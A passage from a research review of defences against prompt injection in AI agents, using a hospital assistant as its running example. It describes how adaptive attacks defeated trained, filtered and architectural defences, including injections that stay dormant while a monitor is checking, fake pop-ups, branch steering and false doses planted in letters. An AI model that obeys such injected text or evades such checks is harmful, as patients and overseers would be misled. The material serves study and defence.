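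Commercial models also do much worse on the separation test than on AgentDojo. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 52.6% of cases on the separation test but 0.2% on AgentDojo, and against Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6% and 2.3%. The separation test uses harmless requests, while AgentDojo's injected tasks would harm the user. These models may therefore have learned to recognise suspicious actions more than to separate instructions from data. If so, they could miss attacks in medicine, where a planted request to prefer one blood-pressure drug over another looks ordinary.

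### What happened when the attacker moved second

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections. In their automated attacks, a program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring texts to produce the next batch. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

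The table compares five separation methods, with results as percentages. The third column gives results for these attacks, which didn't need the model's weights, and the last column gives results for GCG attacks, which do. Jia and colleagues ran the GCG attacks on StruQ and SecAlign, and Meta-SecAlign's developers tested their own models. Because the benchmarks differ, only large differences are meaningful.

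| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, without weights | Adaptive, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1 | over 95 | not reported |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1 | over 95 | not reported |
| StruQ | 0–2 | every case tested | 80–100 |
| SecAlign | 0 | not reported | 46–88 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2 | 96 | 21–47 |

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) presented another attack, built around the models' internal architecture. Narisetty and colleagues report that it broke StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, with success rates of up to 85–95%.

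On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them broke every one. A scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people succeeded, so the result doesn't mean that a typical attacker would succeed every time.

### Why the fixed tests were misleading

One cause is that the training attacks resembled the test attacks. The developers trained StruQ and SecAlign on injected requests unrelated to the user's task, or on crude imitations of a finished exchange, and the fixed tests mostly used the same kinds of attack. Successful adaptive attacks tend to fit the situation. When the StruQ team let another model write the injections, 68% of them were closely related to the user's instruction. Nasr and colleagues found an attack against prompt sandwiching that presented the attacker's task as a step that policy required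 before the user's request could go ahead. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated system messages. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model's internal signal follows a passage's style more than its label. Reserved tokens prevent attackers from forging the label, but attackers can still imitate the style.

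The developers had tried stronger attacks, but these were too generic. The StruQ team's adaptive test used slightly altered delimiters. SecAlign resisted GCG almost completely in its developers' tests, but Jia and colleagues succeeded with an adapted version of GCG. An automated search can fail because the defence is strong or because the search got stuck, and the success rate is low either way. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

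### How much protection remains

These results come from attackers with unusual advantages. GCG can take 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power and often gave their search program the defence's scores as feedback. Reducing the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% is a real benefit against an outsider who sends a single forged letter. Narisetty and colleagues accept that these methods are useful as one layer among several.

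But anyone can download an open model such as Meta-SecAlign and practise attacks on it privately and indefinitely, and the attack with a 96% success rate didn't need the weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation enforced by the model. Nobody has proved this, but the evidence so far supports it. A hospital could reasonably choose a model with this training without relying on the training alone to protect the patient's record from instructions in a letter.

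### Training against an attacker that adapts

Researchers working on image classifiers had already found that training on a fixed collection of manipulated images gave little protection, whereas generating new attacks against the model throughout training gave some. Generating new attacks was too slow for language models when the only good attack was GCG, which takes more than half an hour per example. The SecAlign team judged that even hundreds of processor-hours would not be enough.

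*SecPO* (2026) makes adversarial training practical by using language models as attackers. At each step, one model proposes several injections for every training example, the model in training responds to them, and another model judges which injection worked best. The developer then trains the model on the selected injections, and the next round of attacks targets the updated model. Training a model with 8 billion weights took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. The team also released the injections from one run so that others can skip the search, but these stored injections don't adapt to the model being trained.

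*SecOPD* (2026) changes the training signal instead. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes its own answers and a teacher gives feedback on each token, which is more precise than a preference between two complete answers. A strong adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, the two defences scored 4.7% and 5.5%, so that benchmark alone would have made them look about equally secure.

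The 9.0% result is the most encouraging so far for a separation method under adaptive attack. But the method's developers chose the attack themselves, as StruQ's and SecAlign's developers did, so an independent attempt to break it would be a better test.

### Filters in front of the model

Another option is to screen the model's input instead of changing the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that searches user messages and retrieved documents for suspicious phrases and imitated role labels. In the team's own test, it stopped all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, typically adding a delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The paper's example attack contains the sort of phrase that the filter's rules list, so a perfect score isn't surprising, and the team warns against reading it as a guarantee.

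More sophisticated detectors are small language models trained on examples of injections. Nasr and colleagues got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. A hospital would presumably have this problem with letters, which normally contain instructions such as "stop the warfarin before surgery".

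MELON, another of the twelve defences, checks the agent's behaviour instead of wording. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the data probably triggered it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about this check. When given full information, the attack program learned to write injections that stayed inactive during a summary, and success rose to 95%.

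Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's probes stopped most of the stronger Shade attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Fable 5.1, so a filter can help even against a practised attacker.

### When the data are meant to be read

In one respect, separating instructions from data should be easier for images than for text. The software can always identify which tokens came from an image, and text in a letter or message cannot forge them. A developer could declare that nothing in an image counts as an instruction.

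This rule solves little of the problem, because clinicians often want the model to read the words in an image. A scan may carry the patient's name, the side of the body and a measurement, and a photographed prescription is all text. The false diagnoses on skin photographs and the false status lines in surgical videos contained no instructions, so a model could follow the rule and still report the wrong result. Telling a true label from a false one requires knowledge about the patient or the source, which the label's position in the input doesn't provide.

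Defensive training on text may not carry over to images, even for plain instructions. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that the adaptive image attack from *Repeat-After-Me* worked against one of its own defended models.

The problem is different again when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A button labelled "Continue" is a kind of instruction, and the agent can't do its job without pressing such buttons. The model would have to follow some of the text in the screenshot and reject the rest.

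### Ordinary-looking pop-ups

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested how well current defences handle this. They placed pop-ups over screenshots of ten real websites, including Amazon and the BBC, while an agent worked on a task such as finding the cheapest television. Each pop-up looked like a routine security check, sign-in request or request for permission. Its button led to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page asking for permissions, but the screenshot didn't show the link's address. Combining six pop-ups, three destinations and ten websites gave 180 pages for each of two types of agent, or 360 in total.

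The computer-use agent sees only the screenshot and clicks on coordinates, while the browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The researchers recorded whether each agent reached the attacker's page, whether it interacted with that page, and whether it completed the harmful step before any alarm, which they call compromise. The harmful step was requesting the file, typing something into the sign-in form or granting the permission.

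Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. Detectors examine the page for injections, action guards check each step against the user's task, and prompt defences add warnings or worked examples to the agent's instructions. The team tested ten defences on the computer-use agent and eleven on the browser-use agent.

For the adaptive attack, another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B received a description of the defence and its responses to earlier attempts, and had up to ten rounds to reword the pop-up and adjust the background. The user's task, the kind of pop-up and the button's destination stayed fixed. The table shows, for some of the defences, the percentage of runs that ended in compromise.

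| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | not tested | 92.0 | not tested |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (action guard) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| WASP (warning in the prompt) | 93.7 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| In-context defence (worked examples) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

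Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks compromised both types of agent about 92% of the time. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, with compromise rates of at least 87%, so adaptation made a large difference only where a defence had worked at first, above all with SnapGuard. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of how visually complex the page was. The fixed pages happened to look unusually plain, and changing the background removed that clue.

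The ordinary wording of the pop-ups mattered more. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction all reduced compromise of the browser-use agent to zero when tested on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task. Those defences had apparently learned to recognise obvious attacks.

Without further changes, pages that had compromised Qwen also compromised Gemma-4-12B in 84% of browser-use runs and 92% of computer-use runs, and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 95% and 84%. All three models are fairly small, so a leading commercial model might resist the attacks much better. The bar for compromise is also low, since typing anything into the fake form counts.

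The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained model reduced compromise on the fixed pages to zero, but raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. DeAction, before any retraining, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless browser-use runs. A hospital agent that operates an old record system by clicking would encounter genuine sign-in and permission notices every day, and staff would soon turn off a defence that stopped the agent on most of them.

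Better training probably can't remove this trade-off as long as the defence uses only the screenshot, because a fake notice that a session has expired can match a real one pixel for pixel. But the button in the fake notice leads to a different address, which software outside the model can check before the agent clicks.

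## Can the design of an agent limit what an injection achieves?

Checking a button's destination before an agent clicks it works even when a fake notice has fooled the model. Architectural defences extend this idea to everything an agent does. Their designers assume that some injections will deceive the model, so they add fixed rules outside it about which data may influence which action. Such a rule could stop a forged letter from making the discharge assistant send the record to a stranger, however convincing the letter was. Stopping the letter from changing a dose is harder, because the assistant reads the letter to find out what it recommends.

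Narisetty and colleagues trace the approach to security research from the 1970s. A reference monitor is a program that checks every action against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. Under Biba's integrity model, a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a sensitive action. Applied strictly, this rule would bar the assistant from drafting any order after opening a referral letter. Designers have therefore looked for ways to use a letter's contents while keeping them away from the part of the system that acts.

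### A planner that never reads the letter

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. To summarise a letter, the system would take three steps:

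1. The privileged model requests the letter, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the clinician.

The privileged model sees only the names. An instruction hidden in the letter can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that ordinary software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

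He also called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a different weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return their own address and so receive the document. The attack puts a false value in the data flow without changing the control flow the user wanted. A false dose in a referral letter would corrupt the data flow in the same way.

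### The discharge assistant under CaMeL

The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The planner writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the Python language, before the system reads any untrusted data. For the discharge assistant, a simplified plan might look like this:

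```
letter  = get_referral_letter(patient)
drug    = quarantined_model("Which drug is recommended?", letter, DrugName)
dose    = quarantined_model("What is the daily dose in mg?", letter, Number)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise for the patient", letter, Text)
draft_order(patient, drug, dose)
send_message(patient, summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the plan line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it attaches two lists to each value, one of the sources the value came from and one of the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their sources, so the dose carries the label "referral letter". Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their lists, then allows or denies the call. Policies are short pieces of ordinary code, so they do not follow instructions in injected text.

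If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's record to an outside address, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools. The plan has no line that sends the record, and nothing in the letter can add one. The letter also can't change the message's recipient, which comes from the clinician's request.

Now suppose the letter gives a dose of 250 mg where 25 mg would be right. The quarantined model doesn't even have to malfunction, since 250 is the correct answer to the question in the plan. Without a policy on orders, the next tool call drafts an order for 250 mg. This policy would stop it:

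```
draft_order: deny if "referral letter" is in sources(drug) or sources(dose)
```

Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar rule that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

The policy would also block a correct dose of 25 mg, because it depends on where the number came from, not whether it is right. To draft the order automatically, the plan would need a dose from a source the hospital trusts, such as its own prescribing database. The policy has to cover the drug too. Otherwise the letter could name the wrong drug, the database would supply the standard dose for it, and the order would pass. With both covered, the assistant can't order anything that only the letter recommends and has to leave that decision to a clinician.

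An injection can also exploit conditions in the plan. A plan might order a reduced dose if the letter mentions kidney disease and the standard dose otherwise. Both doses come from the trusted database, but the letter determines which one the patient gets. An interpreter that tracks only the values used to calculate a dose would treat both doses as trusted.

The summary is also unprotected. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded attacks that only produce misleading text, so a letter could still make the quarantined model leave an allergy out of the summary.

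### Labels on data and rules on tool calls

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks origins but chooses one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list its permitted readers. Anything produced from several pieces takes the strictest combination of their labels. If one piece is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result:

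readers(summary) = readers(record) ∩ readers(letter)

Suppose the ward, the patient and the pharmacy may read the record, but only the ward and the patient may read the letter. The assistant then can't send the pharmacy a summary of the record and the letter.

In an ordinary agent with these labels, opening the letter would make the planner's whole input untrusted and block every sensitive action afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding the letter in a variable, as in Willison's pattern, though it hides only data that would change the label. When the planner needs information from the letter, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can allow the agent to pass the answer to the planner because it cannot contain an instruction, though it can still be false.

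With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that most of these teams use for testing. Some attacks succeeded when FIDES hid the data but did not check policies.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach that leaves the agent unchanged. The system checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the discharge assistant, the rules might allow messages only to the patient and the pharmacy. The system would then block a message to any other address, whatever the letter had led the model to write.

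A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the work proceeds. This is a weak point, since an injection could deceive that model as well. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, checks this by searching for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes did.

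On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the results reflect the quality of the model-written rules without the benefit of human review. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of permissions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

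Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. It could block a dose above a fixed maximum, but a wrong dose within the normal range would get through. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions the task requires, which include a false dose in an order the clinician asked for.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules examine | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Tool names and arguments |
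| When the agent plans | Before reading untrusted data | Step by step, with untrusted results hidden | Step by step, as an ordinary agent |
| False dose from a letter | A policy can block it by origin | A policy can block it by origin | Blocked only if it breaks a numerical limit |
| Change to an existing agent | Rebuild it | Replace its planner | Add a check between the agent and its tools |
| AgentDojo attacks | None succeeded within the system's stated scope | None succeeded, with suitable policies | 1.0% succeeded |

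### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The seven-point loss seems modest, but the loss is far larger with other models. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent*, the share of completed tasks fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. They had cut the planner's retry limit from ten to three, but this explains only a small part of the loss, since CaMeL's developers had reported about 35%.

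One reason is that the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out its structure, whereas CaMeL's planner needs a description of the structure in advance. Weaker models make more mistakes when writing this kind of code.

Some tasks also cannot be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one fixed sequence of tool calls can solve from tasks in which the right calls depend on the data. A fixed sequence is enough for "Send the patient a summary of this letter" but not for "Arrange the follow-up this letter asks for", because the follow-up might be a blood test, a scan or nothing. FIDES can handle more of these data-dependent tasks because its planner can request small pieces of information along the way. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using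 o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks switched off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues relax the separation further. In their design, one agent reads the untrusted text and sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second agent, which acts. A detector screens each hint for injections. On AgentDojo, the two agents completed 62.9% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. The team then tried an adaptive attack on a version that fixes software bugs. The reading agent always passed on the attacker's hint when tested on its own, and the complete attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%).

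The design relies on the assumption that only long injections can deceive the strongest models. That may be true of injected instructions, but a false medical claim can be very short. A drug name and a dose fit easily into 100 characters, and a detector that looks for instructions would be unlikely to block them.

### Separating the reader from the sender

Even a simple division of an agent's work can provide much of the protection against unwanted actions. Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested this in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, using an email assistant running on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw. Among 22,899 attack emails from an earlier competition, they found 649 that made a single agent, running on GPT-5-mini, send an unauthorised message. They then divided the work between a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the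 summary. They also tested splitting the summary into fixed fields such as sender, subject and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with fixed format | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, without fixed format | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, with fixed format | 0 | 0% |

Separating the tools clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement from the format alone could be too, because the researchers had selected the 649 attacks for having succeeded once, and some would presumably have failed if the same single agent had read them again.

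The design is also weaker than Willison's, since the actor reads text that the reader wrote. In the full design, 63.7% of the summaries still contained some of the injected content, but the actor didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, didn't test attacks written to survive the summary. They also didn't report how well the divided agent did legitimate work, which matters because an agent that never sent any email would also have scored zero.

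### Agents that work by looking at the screen

CaMeL's approach seems impossible for an agent that operates a computer by sight, because the agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that it can partly work. Their planner writes the complete plan before anyone opens the program or website, with branches for what might appear. At each branch, the system goes through three steps:

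1. A quarantined vision-language model describes the current screen.
2. A quarantined language model compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and answers yes or no.
3. The interpreter follows the matching branch, for instance by clicking at coordinates that the vision-language model supplied.

The plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and much of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Making several independent attempts improved performance, but a hospital would then need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

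Although text on the screen can't add steps to the plan, it can influence which steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's website. Similarly, a hospital agent might plan to cancel an order if an interaction warning is visible and confirm it otherwise. An image that made the vision-language model miss the warning could lead the agent to confirm a dangerous order while still following its plan.

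CaMeL's usual policies don't help much when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A policy can check whether an email is going to a stranger, but a click is just a pair of coordinates, and the same click could log in or delete a record. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and checking the result with an independent model. They found ways around both defences, including fake notices that also appear in the code and small changes to an advertisement's pixels. The false sign-in and permission pop-ups from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' tests would probably still work whenever the plan had a branch for handling such notices.

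### When one agent instructs another

Larger systems often have one agent that hands out tasks to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained an injection, and the coordinator stored them without showing them to its planner. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the entire request as a trusted instruction, so it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

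The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction, which is the only part the receiving planner reads. Variables carry the data, along with a record of its origins.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models with 949 attacks each. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1, where 36.1% succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 24.6% did. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test newer models.

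On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the extra separation in multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so this kind of protection may reduce task completion less when the planners are better. The team ran every test without security policies, so the results show that multi-CaMeL kept injected instructions out of the planners, but not that it would stop a false dose from passing between them.

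### Attackers who know the rules

Training and filtering methods also scored well on fixed tests before Nasr and colleagues broke most of these defences with adaptive attacks. Architectural defences have had much less adaptive testing. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported an independent adaptive test of Progent in which Qwen2.5-7B both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. Their attack presents the malicious action as a routine step that the user has already authorised, so that the rule-writing model will allow it.

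| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably not a strong attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the reassuring wording made the agent less likely to obey, and that this hurt the attack more than deceiving the rule writer helped it. They tested one kind of attack on one small model, with eight user tasks per environment. They didn't try attacks optimised with the model's weights, or attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. The team develops security tools based on the same approach, but they say the result doesn't prove the approach secure.

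In this test, the defense also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so a small model may write rules that are too strict.

Fixed rules will probably hold up better than a detector. Deceiving a detector is usually enough for an attack to succeed, but an attacker who deceives an agent bound by fixed rules still needs a harmful action that the rules allow. In a hospital, such an action may be easy to find, since drafting orders is part of the assistant's job.

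Data can also leak without any forbidden tool call. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system. One works through indirect dependencies. If a plan fetches an outside web page only when the record mentions a certain diagnosis, the page's owner can learn the diagnosis from whether the request arrives. In the other, an attacker's text can make the plan fail only when a private value meets some condition, and whether the later steps run reveals if the condition was met. Each signal may carry only one yes-or-no answer, but that can be enough to reveal a sensitive diagnosis.

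### Wrong labels and the work of writing policies

Rules based on where data came from depend on accurate labels. Willison warned in 2023 that text a user pastes into a request gets the wrong label. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

Hospitals can lose track of where information came from in many ways. A clerk may scan a referral letter into the patient record, or a doctor may copy its medication list into an admission note. If the software labels everything in the record as the hospital's own, a false dose in the letter becomes trusted, and the policy on orders allows it. Labelling the whole record as untrusted would avoid this, but then the assistant could hardly order anything. A useful label would have to stay with a number from the letter each time it is copied, and most record systems were presumably not built to do that.

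Someone also has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's developers list this among its main limitations, along with the fatigue of users who have to approve actions repeatedly. Willison is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires users to think about security policies, because he still finds the access rules of a major cloud service confusing after two decades of work on application security. Progent reduces the work by having a language model draft the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's rules by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them.

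Software can find some mistakes in a plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, maps every path the plan could take and checks each one against the rules. It can enforce an order of events, for example that the assistant checks allergies before sending the discharge message. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and can repair the plan before any tool is called. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it checks only the rules it has been given.

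### A medical report generator

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested least privilege in an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has covid-19. The original version had a single agent with access to every tool. Kearns divided the work between four agents, one each for choosing the tools, finding the patient's details, comparing X-rays and writing the report. Each agent can call only the tools on its own list. He also moved the construction of prompts to the server, where users can't alter them, and added a filter for suspicious text. This design is much looser than CaMeL, because the agent that writes the report still reads untrusted text.

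He planted instructions in the free-text fields of patient encounters and in the X-ray records that the system retrieves, with 20 scenarios for each route, and tried them on five small commercial models. The redesign reduced attack success from 42% to 25% through the free-text fields and from 31% to 10% through the retrieved records. The results differed greatly depending on what the attacker wanted:

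| Attacker's goal | Attempts per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through free text | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Trigger an unintended tool call | 25 | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0.0% |

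Seven tool-call attacks succeeded against the original design. In six of these, the model in the redesigned system still tried to make the call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. The redesign stopped the deception from having any effect without making the models harder to deceive.

Attacks on the diagnosis, which needed no forbidden tool, accounted for 32 of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign. Two of the free-text scenarios imitated a physician's note specifying what probability of covid-19 to report, and both worked on every model under both designs.

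Kearns wrote, ran and scored the attacks by himself, and sorted them by goal after seeing the results. He tried each scenario once per model and design, and didn't adapt any attacks to the finished system. He also changed several things at once, so most of the improvement can't be credited to any single change. The contrast between tool calls and free-text diagnoses is still large enough to be convincing. The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, so unlike with CaMeL, the restrictions came with better performance. One likely reason is that each agent had a simpler job.

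For the remaining attacks, Kearns proposes keeping important values away from the language model. The application runs Covid-Net, a conventional image classifier, on the patient's X-ray, but the classifier's result passes through the agent that writes the report, where injected text can change it. Software could copy the result directly into the finished report and flag any sentence that contradicts it. Kearns hasn't tested this. This method would protect values that a trusted program has calculated from trusted data, but the software would have no trusted source for a dose that appears only in an outside letter.

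## What can stop injected text that merely argues for a wrong decision?

Kearns's redesign blocked every forbidden tool call but few of the free-text attacks on the diagnosis, since the system is allowed to write diagnoses. Input separation doesn't help much either, because a statement that specialists agree on a treatment contains no instruction.

Software also can't delete every opinion from the record, because clinical notes are full of diagnoses and recommendations by people who examined the patient, and a useful assistant has to take them into account. A defence against injected text that argues for a wrong decision therefore has to distinguish unsupported judgements from supported ones.

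### Why a team of agents doesn't outvote the attacker

Some medical systems have several agents discuss a case, in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested whether this helps against injection in two such systems. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case and gives it to a single agent or a team. MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss every case until they agree. The researchers ran both systems with Qwen3.8-27B, and also ran MDAgents with Llama-3.3-70B. They compared the results with those of the same models working alone.

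The main test used 591 MedQA questions. Each attack added a passage to the end of the patient's record, favouring a wrong option that the researchers had picked at random. Two of the eight attacks gave the model an order, one by imitating a completed task and the other by assigning it a persona. The other six, the persuading injections, cited an invented study, an expert consensus, a specialist's opinion or an alert from hospital software, or claimed that the evidence or logic led to the wrong option. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the system answered correctly without the attack but chose the attacker's option with it.

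With Qwen, the attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

Discussion among agents can correct errors when the agents make different ones, so that the majority is right. Here every agent read the same record, including the false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the team agreed on the same wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and almost two-thirds with one. Under attack, that answer was nearly always the one the attacker intended. A team whose members read different sources might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

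### What existing defences miss

Sakib and colleagues then tried seven existing defences. The table shows attack success rates (%) against MDAgents, averaged separately over the two instructing attacks and the six persuading attacks. The last row shows the team's own defence.

| Defence | Qwen, instructing | Qwen, persuading | Llama, instructing | Llama, persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 25 | 98 | 48 |
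| Warning in the prompt | 22 | 17 | 98 | 49 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 30 | 24 | 96 | 42 |
| Delimiters | 29 | 28 | 98 | 50 |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 48 |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 8 | 22 | 14 | 45 |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes injections) | 2 | 20 | 2 | 31 |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | not tested | not tested | 74 | 48 |
| Checking judgements against findings | 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 |

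PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that gave the model instructions but none that argued for a wrong decision. It also blocks the answer for any record it flags, so an attacker could use an obvious injection to stop the system from answering. PromptArmor did better because it removes the suspicious text and lets the system continue. But it flagged none of the persuasive texts from MedMisBench and MPIB, which Sakib's team also used.

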